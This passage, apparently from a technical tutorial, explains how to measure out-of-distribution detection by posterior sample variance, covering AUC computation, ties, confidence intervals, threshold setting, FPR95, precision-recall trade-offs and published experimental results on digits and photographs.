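We can get the same AUC without drawing the curve by pairing every OOD input with every ID input and finding the fraction of pairs in which the OOD input has the higher variance. Here there are 4 × 5 = 20 pairs. The OOD input at 0.04 has a higher variance than three ID inputs, the one at 0.10 is higher than four, and those at 0.30 and 0.40 are higher than all five. That makes 17 pairs out of 20, or 0.85.

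To see why the two calculations always agree when no scores are equal, look at one step to the right. An ID input causes it, and its width is one divided by the number of ID inputs, $n_I$. At that moment the detector has already flagged exactly those OOD inputs that score higher than this ID input, so the height of the curve is their number divided by $n_O$, the number of OOD inputs. The rectangle under the step therefore has an area of

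$$\frac{1}{n_I} \times \frac{\text{OOD inputs that score higher}}{n_O}.$$

The areas of the rectangles for all the ID inputs add up to the fraction of ID-OOD pairs in which the OOD input has the higher variance.

For whole populations of inputs, the sum becomes an integral. If $f_I(t)$ is the probability density of ID scores, lowering the threshold by a tiny amount $dt$ adds $f_I(t)\,dt$ to the FPR. *On the Geometry of Receiver Operating Characteristic and Precision-Recall Curves* (2025) gives this proof, which in the present notation reads

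$$\text{AUC} = \int \text{TPR}(t)\,f_I(t)\,dt = \int \Pr(S_O > t)\,f_I(t)\,dt = \Pr(S_O > S_I),$$

where $S_O$ and $S_I$ are the scores of a random OOD input and an independent random ID input. The result doesn't depend on the shape of either distribution, a point that Hanley and McNeil (1982) stress in *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic*. They wrote for radiologists, and their picture of the AUC is easy to remember. Show a doctor one scan from a sick patient and one from a healthy patient, and ask which is which. The area is the doctor's chance of getting it right.

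An AUC of 0.85 does not mean that the detector classifies 85% of inputs correctly. In the nine-input example, the detector classifies at most seven inputs (78%) correctly at any threshold.

Statisticians know the pair count as the Mann–Whitney $U$ statistic, or the Wilcoxon rank-sum statistic in a slightly different form. It offers a shortcut, because 5,000 ID and 5,000 OOD inputs make 25 million pairs but need only one sort. Rank all the scores from lowest to highest and add up the ranks of the OOD inputs to get $R$. Each OOD input's rank counts the ID inputs below it, plus itself and any lower-scoring OOD inputs. The parts that involve only OOD inputs add up to $1 + 2 + \dots + n_O$, so one has to subtract them:

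$$U = R - \frac{n_O(n_O+1)}{2}, \qquad \text{AUC} = \frac{U}{n_O\,n_I}$$

In the example, the OOD inputs have ranks 4, 6, 8 and 9, so $R$ is 27, $U$ is 17 and the AUC is again 0.85. *ROC Curves for Spatial Point Patterns and Presence-Absence Data* (2025) gives the same formula for the AUC but describes $U$ as the rank sum, without the subtraction. That would give the example an AUC of 1.35, above the maximum possible value of 1.

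### Ties

When an OOD input and an ID input have exactly the same score, the pair counts as half a win. *Reasoning About Generalization via Conditional Mutual Information* (2020) interprets the half as breaking ties at random. If the OOD variance of 0.04 were 0.05 instead, it would tie with one ID input, and the AUC would be 17.5/20, or 0.875. A threshold of 0.05 would add both inputs at once, so the curve would run diagonally from (0.2, 0.75) to (0.4, 1). The triangle under the diagonal has half the area of the rectangle that a full win would contribute, which accounts for the half point.

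Exact ties are rare for a variance computed from logits, but common for coarse scores, such as the number of ensemble members that disagree with the majority, and for probabilities so close to 1 that the computer stores them as exactly 1. The way a program counts ties can then greatly change the AUC it reports. If every input gets the same score, the AUC is 0.5, but a program that counts ties as wins would report 1.

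A coarse scale can also slightly reduce the accuracy of the AUC. In an example from Hanley and McNeil, one reader rated 109 brain scans from 1 to 5. The staircase method with half points for ties gave an area of 0.893, compared with 0.911 for a smooth curve fitted to the same ratings.

### What high and low values mean

An AUC of 1 means that every OOD input in the test scored above every ID input, so some threshold separates the two groups without error. An AUC of 0.5 means that an OOD input is as likely to score below an ID input as above it, which can happen even when the two groups have different score distributions. For example, if every ID input had a variance of 0.05, and half the OOD inputs had 0.01 and the other half 0.40, the AUC would be 0.5 although the two groups share no values.

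An AUC below 0.5 means that the variance is usually lower on OOD inputs than on ID ones. For example, if the AUC is 0.15 and there are no ties, the ID input has the higher variance in 85% of pairs. The linear model from earlier had a variance of 0.0099 at the training inputs and zero at the unseen input (0, 0), so the detector would have an AUC of 0 on a test set made up of such inputs.

AUCs far below 0.5 also occur in practice with other scores. In Raina and Schmah's tests, an ordinary network trained on 500 digits had an AUC of 0.056 on characters from other alphabets when they used its largest logit as the score. The unfamiliar character's largest logit exceeded the digit's in about 94% of pairs.

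Before interpreting a low AUC, one should check that the code has not mixed up the sign of the score or the positive class, since either mistake turns an AUC of 0.85 into 0.15. If the code is right, reversing the score to claim the 0.85 amounts to choosing the detector after seeing the OOD data, and the reversed score may fail on the next dataset. Zhang and colleagues tested a network that estimates ages from photographs of faces, using pictures of textures and of places as the OOD inputs. Softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.584 on textures and 0.397 on places. Reversing it would raise the AUC on places to 0.603 but lower the AUC on textures to 0.416.

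The best possible AUC can also be below 1. Paplhám, Waegeman and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Epistemic Uncertainty*, recall that the ideal score is the likelihood ratio, which is an input's probability density under the OOD distribution divided by its density under the ID distribution. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no other score achieves a higher TPR at any FPR.

Suppose each input is a single number, spread evenly between 0 and 1 for ID inputs and between 0.5 and 1.5 for OOD inputs. Half of the OOD inputs lie above 1, so a detector can rank them above every ID input. The other half lie between 0.5 and 1, where a detector can rank them above the ID inputs below 0.5 but can't distinguish them from the rest. AUC counts each tie as half, so the first group scores 1 and the second scores 0.75, which makes the highest possible AUC 0.875. The same kind of overlap occurs when a digit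 classifier's OOD set contains the letter "I", which can look like the digit 1.

The likelihood ratio depends only on the densities of the inputs, whereas posterior sample variance also depends on the labels, the network and the prior. A high AUC shows that the two quantities happen to give similar enough rankings of the test inputs.

### Variance and standard deviation get the same AUC

The AUC depends only on which input in each pair scores higher, so applying a strictly increasing function to the scores leaves it unchanged. If $g$ is such a function, then $g(a) > g(b)$ exactly when $a > b$, so the order within each pair stays the same. The square root is strictly increasing for values of zero or more, so the standard deviation has the same AUC as the variance. The logarithm of the variance also has the same AUC, provided all the variances are positive.

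The transformation has to apply to the final score. Suppose one input has logit variances of 4 and 0 for two classes, and another has 1.44 for both. Adding the variances gives 4 and 2.88, so the first input scores higher. Adding the standard deviations gives 2 and 2.4, so the second input scores higher.

Any rescaling of the scores also has to be the same for every input. A common mistake is to rescale each dataset separately, for instance by dividing all its scores by the largest one. In the nine-input example, this means dividing the ID variances by 0.20 and the OOD variances by 0.40. The pair count drops to 13.5 out of 20, and the AUC falls from 0.85 to 0.675, although the detector has not changed.

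### How precise an estimate is

A different sample of test images would give a slightly different AUC. Hanley and McNeil provide a formula for the standard error, the typical size of this variation. With $A$ for the AUC, it is

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{A(1-A) + (n_O-1)(Q_1-A^2) + (n_I-1)(Q_2-A^2)}{n_O\,n_I}}.$$

$Q_1$ is the probability that two random OOD inputs both score above one random ID input, and $Q_2$ is the probability that one random OOD input scores above two random ID inputs. The formula includes them because pairs that share an input are not independent. For example, an ID digit with unusually high variance is misranked in many pairs at once.

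Both probabilities can come from counting triples in the test data, but a good approximation needs only the AUC:

$$Q_1 \approx \frac{A}{2-A}, \qquad Q_2 \approx \frac{2A^2}{1+A}$$

These expressions are exact if the scores in both groups follow exponential distributions. Hanley and McNeil found that other distributions gave similar standard errors, which were usually slightly smaller when the AUC was 0.8 or more.

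For a realistic case, take the test by Raina and Schmah with 5,000 digits and 5,000 images of clothing. Mutual information had an AUC of 0.9375 for the network trained on 5,000 digits. The approximations give $Q_1 = 0.8824$ and $Q_2 = 0.9073$, and $A^2$ is 0.8789. Then

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.0586 + 4999 \times 0.00345 + 4999 \times 0.02835}{25{,}000{,}000}} \approx 0.0025.$$

A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.933 to 0.942. With so many images, the choice of test images hardly matters.

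Small test sets give imprecise AUC estimates. With nine inputs and an AUC of 0.85, the standard error is 0.14, and the confidence interval runs from 0.57 to 1.13, even though an AUC cannot exceed 1. The smaller of the two groups limits the precision. If Raina and Schmah had used only 100 clothing images, the standard error would have been about 0.017, and raising the number of digits from 5,000 to 9,000 would not have reduced it noticeably.

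The interval is symmetric, but real estimates are skewed when the AUC is close to 1, so it is better then to use a bootstrap. This method imitates drawing new test sets:

1. Compute the score of every test input once.
2. Draw $n_I$ scores at random from the ID scores, putting each one back before the next draw, and draw $n_O$ from the OOD scores in the same way.
3. Compute the AUC of the drawn scores.
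4. Repeat the second and third steps 2,000 times, and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

In the nine-input example, one bootstrap draw might contain the ID variances 0.01, 0.02, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.20 and the OOD variances 0.04, 0.04, 0.10 and 0.40. The OOD variance is higher in 15 of the 20 pairs, so this draw has an AUC of 0.75. If several test images show the same object or come from the same patient, each draw should sample whole groups of images, because near-copies add little information. The bootstrap fails when the test AUC is exactly 1, because every draw also gives 1 and the interval has zero width, even with only nine inputs. The Hanley–McNeil formula also gives a zero-width interval in this case.

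To compare two scores on the same images, one should compute both AUCs on each bootstrap draw and look at their difference. In Raina and Schmah's clothing test, predictive entropy had an AUC of 0.9422, just inside the interval for mutual information. This doesn't show that the scores are equally good. An image that is hard for one score is often hard for the other, so the difference between their AUCs may vary much less than either AUC.

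Detecting a difference between AUCs from two independent test sets takes many more inputs. Hanley and McNeil calculate that an 80% chance of detecting the difference between AUCs of 0.825 and 0.900 requires 176 in-distribution and 176 out-of-distribution inputs for each AUC.

### Training the model again

These intervals describe one trained model. Retraining it with a different random seed changes the posterior samples and therefore the AUC. More test images cannot reduce this variation.

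The variation in AUC between random seeds is often larger than the error from sampling images. *DUO* (2026), which presents a detector based on an image-generating model, reports the standard deviation of its average AUC over five seeds as 0.004 with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data and 0.017 with CIFAR-100, where the average AUC was only 0.680. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a standard error of about 0.005 for an AUC of 0.680 with 5,000 images in each group.

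The variation also differs between scores. *Revisiting Out-of-Distribution Detection in Semantic Difference Space* (2024) trained classifiers on dog breeds with nine seeds and tested them on unseen breeds. Softmax confidence had an AUC of 0.739 with a standard deviation of 0.005, while a gradient-based score had a standard deviation of 0.017. *Hybrid Neural World Models* (2026) retrained simulators of physical systems three times. The standard deviation of the AUC for a warning signal reached 0.06 in the worst case, but the qualitative pattern was the same for every seed.

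Three runs give only a rough estimate of the average AUC. If the AUCs have a standard deviation of 0.01 across runs, the 95% interval for the average is about ±0.025. Five runs with the same standard deviation would halve that interval. For a deep ensemble, each run requires training a new ensemble, so five independent runs of a five-network ensemble require 25 networks. Reusing networks across ensembles saves computation but makes the results look more stable than they are.

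Some papers report how much the AUC varies between OOD datasets, which readers can easily mistake for an error margin. For a network trained on 1,000 digits, Raina and Schmah give mutual information an average AUC of 0.904 with a standard deviation of 0.041. That standard deviation is taken across four OOD datasets, with AUCs from 0.840 to 0.953. It doesn't measure how much the AUC would change with new images or a new training run.

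### A sound test

The ID inputs in the test must be new to the model. The posterior samples agree more closely on the images they were trained on, so using those images would make the ID variances too low and the AUC too high. Any choices about the detector also require data separate from the training and final test sets. For CIFAR-10, Zhang and colleagues train on 50,000 images and divide the 10,000 official test images into 1,000 for these choices and 9,000 for the final result.

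A detector based on variance involves many choices, such as the prior variance, the dropout rate, the number of samples, and whether to use logits or probabilities. Making these choices based on the AUC on the test OOD set will make the reported AUC too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues therefore make them on separate OOD images whose classes do not appear in the OOD test sets, and *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) follows the same rule.

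Tuning a detector on half of an OOD dataset and testing it on the other half is not enough to show that it works on other OOD datasets. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Dataset identity, not novelty*, fitted detectors either on half of the dataset they would be tested on or only on other OOD datasets. On networks trained on CIFAR-100, a linear combination of internal features had an AUC of 0.945 in the first case and 0.747 in the second. A score that used no OOD data had an AUC of 0.808, so the fitting had made detection worse on new datasets. The detector had learned to recognise the particular dataset it was fitted on, and testing it on new images from that dataset could not reveal this.

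Tuning a single constant inflated the AUC much less. Picking it on the test dataset rather than on other datasets raised the AUC by 0.005 on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and by 0.015 on CIFAR-100. When Lee and Kang picked it on the benchmark's designated validation set, the AUC was not inflated. So choosing one dropout rate this way is probably safe, but training a combination of many scores is not.

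All images should go through the same preparation, including resizing, cropping, colour conversion and compression. Otherwise the detector may respond to differences in processing instead of content. Zhang and colleagues excluded two popular OOD datasets because resizing had left visible artefacts that made detection trivial.

They also removed 1,203 images from one OOD dataset and 1,305 from another because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes. Leaving such images in lowers the AUC. If 10% of an OOD set consists of images that score like ID images, a detector with a true AUC of 0.95 would have a measured AUC of only 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.905.

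Each OOD dataset should get its own AUC, because the result depends heavily on the choice of dataset. Pooling the datasets weights each one by its size. Two of the near OOD sets for ImageNet contain 49,000 and 5,879 images. If a detector had an AUC of 0.70 on the larger set and 0.90 on the smaller one, the pooled AUC would be 0.72, which would not show that the detector works well on the smaller set.

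## Setting the alarm threshold, and what the AUC leaves out

The AUC summarizes performance across all thresholds, but a detector in use has only one. Someone has to choose it before knowing which OOD inputs will arrive, so the usual method is to pick the threshold that gives a target false-positive rate on ID data alone.

### A threshold from ID data

To set a threshold that flags 5% of digits, we compute the variance for each of 1,000 digits that weren't used in training and take the 50th highest. A new digit from the same distribution then has about a 5% chance of scoring at least that high.

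The actual rate depends on which digits are in the held-out set. With $n$ held-out inputs and a target rate of $p$, the typical error is about $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$. Here that is 0.7 percentage points, so the true rate usually lies between 3.6% and 6.4%. If the target were 0.1%, the threshold would depend on a single digit, and the typical error would be as large as the target.

The held-out digits need the same treatment as later inputs, including the same number of posterior samples. Suppose the outputs are Gaussian and every digit has a true variance of 1. With 500 samples, 95% of the variance estimates fall below 1.11, so a threshold of 1.11 flags 5% of digits. With five samples, the same threshold flags 35%, because the estimates vary much more.

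At a fixed false-positive rate, the true-positive rate can still vary. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) measured by how much. The researchers tested two detectors on networks trained on CIFAR-10: ODIN, which adjusts the softmax confidence of an ordinary network, and the Spectral-normalized Neural Gaussian Process (SNGP). They gave each detector a single threshold that flagged 5% of the in-distribution images.

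| OOD images | ODIN: AUC | ODIN: missed | SNGP: AUC | SNGP: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet (varied photographs) | 0.991 | 4.3% | 0.974 | 14.1% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.979 | 11.4% | 0.991 | 5.0% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.899 | 50.9% | 0.991 | 5.0% |

An AUC of 0.899 looks respectable, but ODIN missed half of the house numbers. The ID data gave no warning of this.

The researchers also tried using OOD images from CIFAR-100 to set the threshold at the point where both kinds of error were equally common. ODIN then missed only 17% of the house numbers, but its false-positive rate rose to 19.6%. They accept either method, provided that the threshold stays the same for every test dataset and that no test dataset influences it.

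### FPR95 has two meanings

Many papers report FPR95 along with the AUC. If OOD is the positive class, as in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022), FPR95 is the share of ID inputs that the detector flags at the threshold where it catches 95% of OOD inputs. If ID is the positive class, FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts at the threshold where it accepts 95% of ID inputs.

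The two conventions give different values in the earlier example with nine inputs. Catching at least 95% of the four OOD inputs means catching all of them. This takes a threshold of 0.04, which also flags two of the five ID inputs, so FPR95 is 40%. Accepting at least 95% of the ID inputs means accepting all five. The detector then also accepts two of the four OOD inputs, those at 0.04 and 0.10, so FPR95 is 50%.

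*Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2020) counts ID as positive, and so does *Out of Distribution Detection for Efficient Continual Learning in Quality Prediction* (2025), a paper on arc welding. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues found both conventions in the literature, as well as papers that don't say which they use. They list the 2022 version of the OpenOOD benchmark as counting ID as positive, whereas version 1.5 counts OOD as positive. An FPR95 of 20% can therefore mean that the detector flags 20% of ID inputs or that it misses 20% of OOD inputs.

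The version with ID as positive suits a threshold set from ID data, and the "missed" columns above are examples of it. The other version needs OOD data to set the threshold, so the threshold changes with the OOD dataset.

### When unfamiliar inputs are rare

Test sets often contain similar numbers of ID and OOD inputs, but in deployment OOD inputs may be rare. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD, and the detector has a true-positive rate of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05. Out of 100,000 inputs, 100 are OOD and 99,900 are ID. The detector raises 80 correct alarms and 4,995 false ones. If a person needs a minute to check each alarm, finding those 80 inputs takes about 85 hours.

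Precision is the share of alarms that are correct, here 80 out of 5,075, or 1.6%. With $\pi$ for the share of inputs that are OOD (the base rate), it is

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi \cdot \text{TPR}}{\pi \cdot \text{TPR} + (1-\pi)\cdot\text{FPR}}.$$

The same detector has a precision of 94% on a test set with equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs. The problem doesn't show up in accuracy, because a detector that never raises an alarm is right 99.9% of the time when 1 in 1,000 inputs is OOD.

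The false-positive rate would have to fall to 0.08% for half of the alarms to be correct at the same true-positive rate. Setting a threshold that strict to within a typical error of a tenth of the target rate takes about 125,000 held-out ID inputs, and MNIST has only 70,000 digits in total.

### Precision-recall curves

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall (the true-positive rate) over all thresholds. A common summary is average precision, which approximates the area under the curve. It is the mean of the precisions obtained by setting the threshold at each OOD input's score in turn. In the nine-input example, the precisions are 1, 1, 0.75 and 0.67, so the average precision is 0.85, about the same as the ROC AUC.

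Now suppose each ID input appears 100 times, so there are 500 ID inputs and still four OOD ones. The average precision drops to 0.51, but the AUC remains 0.85. Researchers disagree about which behaviour is better.

Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, argue for using precision when positives are rare. In one of their simulations, a classifier found 500 of 1,000 positives at a false-positive rate of 16%. About three-quarters of its alarms were correct when there were 1,000 negatives, but only about a quarter when there were 10,000. Both cases gave the same point on the ROC curve, so a reader could easily overlook the difference. *Metrics reloaded* (2022), a guide to evaluating image analysis, also warns that the AUC neglects precision and recommends average precision, with the rare class as the positive one.

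Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues (2024), in *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets*, reply that the ROC curve is supposed to be independent of the base rate. Anyone who knows the base rate can calculate the precision from a point on the curve. Average precision combines the classifier's quality with the make-up of one dataset, and they found no simple correction to separate the two.

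They also identify a case where adding negatives does change the AUC, which rises if the added negatives are unusually easy. Adding five very clear digits with variances of 0.005 to the nine-input example raises the AUC from 0.85 to 0.925, while the average precision stays at 0.85. Padding a test set with easy ID images therefore raises the AUC without making the detector's alarms more reliable.

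McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, prove what separates the two summaries. In the present notation, and with no ties,

$$\text{AUC} = 1 - \mathbb{E}\left[\text{FPR}(S_O)\right], \qquad \text{AUPRC} = 1 - (1-\pi)\,\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\text{FPR}(S_O)}{\Pr(S \ge S_O)}\right].$$

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, $S_O$ is the score of a random OOD input, and $S$ is the score of a random input, in-distribution or OOD. The AUC weights all false positives equally, but those with very high scores lower the AUPRC most. This is because the AUPRC divides by the share of inputs the detector flags, which is small at high thresholds.

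In the nine-input example, two neighbouring pairs are in the wrong order. An ID input at 0.20 ranks just above an OOD input at 0.10, and an ID input at 0.05 ranks just above an OOD input at 0.04. Correcting the order of either pair alone raises the AUC to 0.90, but average precision rises to 0.92 for the upper pair and only to 0.89 for the lower one.

The choice of metric should therefore depend on which errors do more harm. If false alarms are worse, average precision is suitable because it gives the most weight to high-scoring inputs. If missing an OOD input is much worse, the low-scoring OOD inputs matter most, and average precision gives them the least weight however rare they are. McDermott and colleagues also show that choosing models by AUPRC can favour groups in which positives are more common. For a detector that serves two hospitals, this could mainly improve detection at the one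 that receives more unfamiliar scans.

A benchmark's average precision is a poor guide to precision in use, because the benchmark's designers chose the number of OOD images. It is more useful to report the true-positive rate at a few low false-positive rates and to calculate the precision for several plausible base rates.

### Two detectors with the same AUC

Suppose detector A scores half of the OOD inputs above every ID input and ranks the other half at random among the ID inputs. Detector B scores every OOD input above the lower-scoring half of the ID inputs and ranks it at random within the upper half.

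In a random pair, A ranks the OOD input higher with probability $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.5 = 0.75$. The probability for B is the same, because half of the time the ID input comes from the lower half and B always ranks the OOD input higher, and otherwise B ranks it higher half of the time. But the two detectors behave very differently at any particular threshold.

| | Detector A | Detector B |
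|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| OOD inputs caught at 1% false positives | 50.5% | 2% |
| OOD inputs caught at 10% false positives | 55% | 20% |
| OOD inputs caught at 50% false positives | 75% | 100% |

A is much better if the operator can tolerate only a few false alarms. B is better if the operator must catch every OOD input, because it can do that while still clearing half of the ID inputs.

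At a base rate of 1 in 1,000, out of 100,000 inputs, A can miss 50 OOD inputs and raise no false alarms, while B can miss none and raise 49,950 false alarms. B therefore raises 999 false alarms for each miss it avoids, so A is better as long as one missed OOD input is less bad than 999 false alarms.

These detectors are artificial, but smoother score distributions behave similarly. Saito and Rehmsmeier simulated two classifiers that both had an AUC of 0.8. The classifiers' score distributions imply that, at a false-positive rate of 1%, one catches 32% of the positives and the other catches 4%.

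A partial AUC makes such differences visible by measuring the area only up to a maximum false-positive rate. Up to 10%, the areas for A and B are 0.0525 and 0.01. A standard rescaling, the McClish correction, makes 0.5 the value for random guessing and 1 the value for a perfect detector:

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\text{area} - 0.005}{0.1 - 0.005}\right)$$

This gives 0.75 for A and 0.53 for B. Richardson and colleagues recommend partial AUC when only the highest scores matter, and use a limit of 10%. That limit is high when OOD inputs are rare, since it allows 9,990 false alarms in the example with 100,000 inputs. A limit of 0.1% would be more realistic, but with 5,000 ID test images, only the five highest ID scores would affect the result.

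### The size of the scores

The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so an old threshold can stop working while the AUC stays the same. In the nine-input example, a threshold of 0.10 catches three of the four OOD inputs. If a newly trained model gives every input a tenth of the previous variance, the AUC is still 0.85, but the highest variance is 0.04 and the detector never raises an alarm. Posterior samples do disagree less in some larger models while the AUC stays about the same, so each new model needs a new threshold, set on held-out ID data.

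Humblot-Renaux and colleagues make a related objection, that the AUC ignores how widely ID and OOD scores are separated. Two detectors can both have an AUC of 1 even if one leaves a wide gap between the scores and the other leaves almost none. With a narrow gap, a slightly misplaced threshold causes many errors. They propose the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which is the average of the areas under two curves, the false-positive rate and the share of missed OOD inputs, each plotted against the threshold. Scores must lie between 0 and 1, and a lower AUTC is better.

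The area under the false-positive curve equals the average ID score, and the area under the other curve equals one minus the average OOD score. The measure therefore reduces to

$$\text{AUTC} = \frac{1 + \bar S_I - \bar S_O}{2},$$

where $\bar S_I$ and $\bar S_O$ are the two averages. It rewards a large difference between them and ignores everything else about the distributions.

This makes the AUTC awkward to use with posterior sample variance. In the nine-input example, the AUTC is 0.43 for the variance and 0.40 for the standard deviation, although both can produce the same alarms. The variance of a single probability, computed by dividing by $M$, also cannot exceed 0.25, so without rescaling even a perfect detector could not have an AUTC below 0.375. Logit variance has no upper limit, so it would need a transformation to fit between 0 and 1, and that transformation would also affect the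 AUTC.

A better AUTC does not guarantee fewer errors. On Tiny ImageNet, SNGP had a better (lower) AUTC than ODIN, 0.264 against 0.336, but it missed more than three times as many OOD images when the threshold was set to flag 5% of ID images. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that the AUTC is sensitive to transformations, and they leave open whether wider separation leads to more robust detection. Their plots of both error rates against the threshold are probably more useful than the AUTC itself.

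### How much depends on the OOD set and the training recipe

Even a carefully measured AUC describes only one network and one choice of OOD images. In *One Model, Many Behaviors* (January 2026), Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger tested how much each of these matters. They applied 21 detectors to each of 56 versions of ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier. All the versions were trained on ImageNet, but with different recipes. The eight OOD test datasets fell into four categories: near, far, extreme (such as handwritten digits) and synthetic.

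The OOD category accounted for 34% of the variance in AUC. The interaction between recipe and detector accounted for another 21%, far more than either did alone, which means that a recipe can help one detector and harm another. Without the near OOD datasets, on which all the detectors struggled, the interaction's share rose to 33%.

More accurate classifiers were not reliably better at detecting out-of-distribution inputs. Up to the standard recipe's accuracy of 76%, the AUC tended to rise with accuracy (rank correlation 0.38). Above 76%, it tended to fall slightly (−0.08). Several detectors did best, or nearly best, with the standard recipe, which their inventors had probably used to develop them.

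Softmax confidence also had a higher average AUC when the network classified the ID images correctly (0.907) than when it misclassified them (0.677). A detector that compares statistics from many layers of the network scored 0.897 in both cases. Softmax confidence therefore succeeds partly by recognising easy ID images.

None of the 21 detectors compares posterior samples, so the study doesn't measure how the training recipe affects disagreement between them. But there is no obvious reason why variance would be unaffected. Some recipes, such as training on blends of two images, narrowed the distribution of the largest logit, and a posterior-based detector might use the variance of that logit across samples as a score.

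Changing the whole subject matter can have an even larger effect. In *SABRE*, Wisell and Sekeh (2026) applied nine detectors to one fixed image encoder, a network that turns images into lists of features. A detector that compares images with the names of the ID classes had an AUC of 0.977 at separating everyday photographs from pictures of plants and animals. On microscope images of bowel tissue, with different ID and OOD classes, its AUC was 0.312. The AUC of Mahalanobis distance fell only from 0.931 to 0.796. These detectors don't use posterior samples either, but the results are a good reason to test a detector on the kind of data it will be used on.

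Wisell and Sekeh do this with a small labelled sample from the new domain, and give no weight to detectors that do no better than chance on it. As few as 50 labelled images were enough to rule out the detectors that ranked tissue the wrong way round. But the sample has to include OOD examples, so the user must already have some idea of what the unfamiliar inputs look like.

### Looking at what the detector accepts

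D'Angelo and Henning point out that OOD inputs include everything outside the training distribution, so no collection of test datasets can cover them. They recommend instead searching for low-variance inputs, which the detector accepts, and checking whether those inputs resemble the training data.

In their two-dimensional examples, they draw candidate inputs at random and keep low-variance inputs more often than high-variance ones. If variance reflects $p(x)$ well, the remaining inputs should look like new training examples. A two-sample statistical test can quantify the difference between the two sets.

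This check would quickly expose the fault in the earlier linear model with one unused feature. All the training inputs had a first feature of 1 or −1, but the variance is lowest at (0, 0), so many of the generated inputs would lie near (0, 0), where there were no training data. An ordinary test would find this only if someone had thought to include such inputs.

The check is harder for images, because random pixels almost never form anything like a digit. One would have to search for low-variance images step by step, and could miss some. A meaningless image with low variance proves that the detector can miss out-of-distribution inputs, but a search that finds only digits may have been too narrow. D'Angelo and Henning expect most Bayesian neural networks to fail the check, since the networks' variance is generally low in places far from any training data.

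## How well the signal has detected unfamiliar inputs in experiments

A disagreement score is worth using only if it detects OOD inputs better than two simpler scores. The first is the softmax entropy of one ordinary network, which needs only one run per input, so this comparison tests whether the extra samples help. The second is the predictive entropy of the posterior samples, which takes the same computation as a disagreement score but also counts the uncertainty that the samples share. This comparison tests whether measuring disagreement separately improves detection.

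Published tests mostly measure disagreement by mutual information rather than variance. Their results conflict, in good part because they use different comparisons.

### Digits and small training sets

Raina and Schmah trained a small convolutional network on 500, 1,000 or 5,000 digits with mean-field variational inference and drew 500 samples. They also trained the same network in the ordinary way, without a prior. The OOD images showed clothing, handwritten characters from other alphabets, Japanese characters and printed letters. The AUCs after training on 5,000 digits were:

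| Score | Clothing | Other alphabets | Japanese | Printed letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.793 | 0.717 | 0.840 | 0.825 |
| Nearest neighbours, one network | 0.953 | 0.973 | 0.929 | 0.906 |
| Mutual information, 500 samples | 0.938 | 0.995 | 0.951 | 0.929 |
| Predictive entropy, 500 samples | 0.942 | 0.999 | 0.951 | 0.932 |
| Largest average logit, 500 samples | 0.982 | 1.000 | 0.945 | 0.929 |

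Mutual information clearly beat the entropy of a single network. At the threshold that catches 95% of the clothing, it wrongly flagged 21% of the digits, compared with 71% for the single network. But predictive entropy did slightly better than mutual information on all four datasets. The largest average logit, which ignores disagreement between the samples, also did slightly better on average. Using samples therefore helped, but these results give no evidence that disagreement between them was the reason.

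The size of the improvement also depends on which score is used for the single network. With softmax entropy, one ordinary network had an average AUC of 0.794, against 0.953 for mutual information. The nearest-neighbour score compares a new image's logits with those of the training images, and adjusts the distance for how close the image is to each class. Using this score instead raised the single network's average to 0.940, which removed most of the gap.

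With 500 training digits, the single network's softmax entropy had an average AUC of 0.468, slightly worse than guessing, while mutual information averaged 0.867. The single network was also a much worse classifier, with 84.2% accuracy against 92.6% for the Bayesian one. Much of the difference in detection may therefore come from overfitting in the single network, which a prior helps to prevent. At this training size, disagreement clearly beat predictive entropy only on Japanese characters, with AUCs of 0.861 and 0.753 respectively.

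The samples were also not quite posterior samples, because Raina and Schmah gave the Kullback–Leibler term a tenth of its proper weight in training. The prior therefore influenced the approximation less than Bayes' theorem prescribes.

### The collapse on photographs

The same researchers found almost the opposite on photographs. They took an 18-layer network pretrained on ImageNet, built a prior from its weights, and trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images. For comparison, they fine-tuned the same network in the ordinary way.

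| Score | House numbers | CIFAR-100 | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax entropy, one network | 0.908 | 0.827 | 0.925 | 0.959 |
| Mutual information, 500 samples | 0.790 | 0.784 | 0.608 | 0.564 |
| Predictive entropy, 500 samples | 0.911 | 0.834 | 0.934 | 0.969 |

Mutual information scored far below a single network on every dataset. Predictive entropy scored less than one percentage point higher than the single network on average, a small gain for 500 runs per image.

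The textures generally produced more disagreement than the lowest-scoring 45% of CIFAR-10 images but less than most of the others, which the AUC of 0.564 alone does not show. The threshold that caught 95% of the textures flagged 55% of the CIFAR-10 images, compared with the 95% expected from random scores. The other 45% scored below nearly all the textures, which contributes about 0.43 to the AUC. For the total to be only 0.564, a texture must have outscored a flagged CIFAR-10 image at most a quarter of the time.

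Raina and Schmah attribute the weaker CIFAR-10 result to the prior, which was a single Gaussian for each weight on CIFAR-10 and a mixture of two on the digits. They suggest that flexible priors with several peaks give better estimates of epistemic uncertainty. But both Gaussians in the mixture were centred on zero, so the digit prior also had only one peak. The approximate posterior was a single Gaussian per weight in both experiments. The network, the images and the use of pretrained weights also differed between the experiments, so the comparison cannot isolate the effect of the prior.

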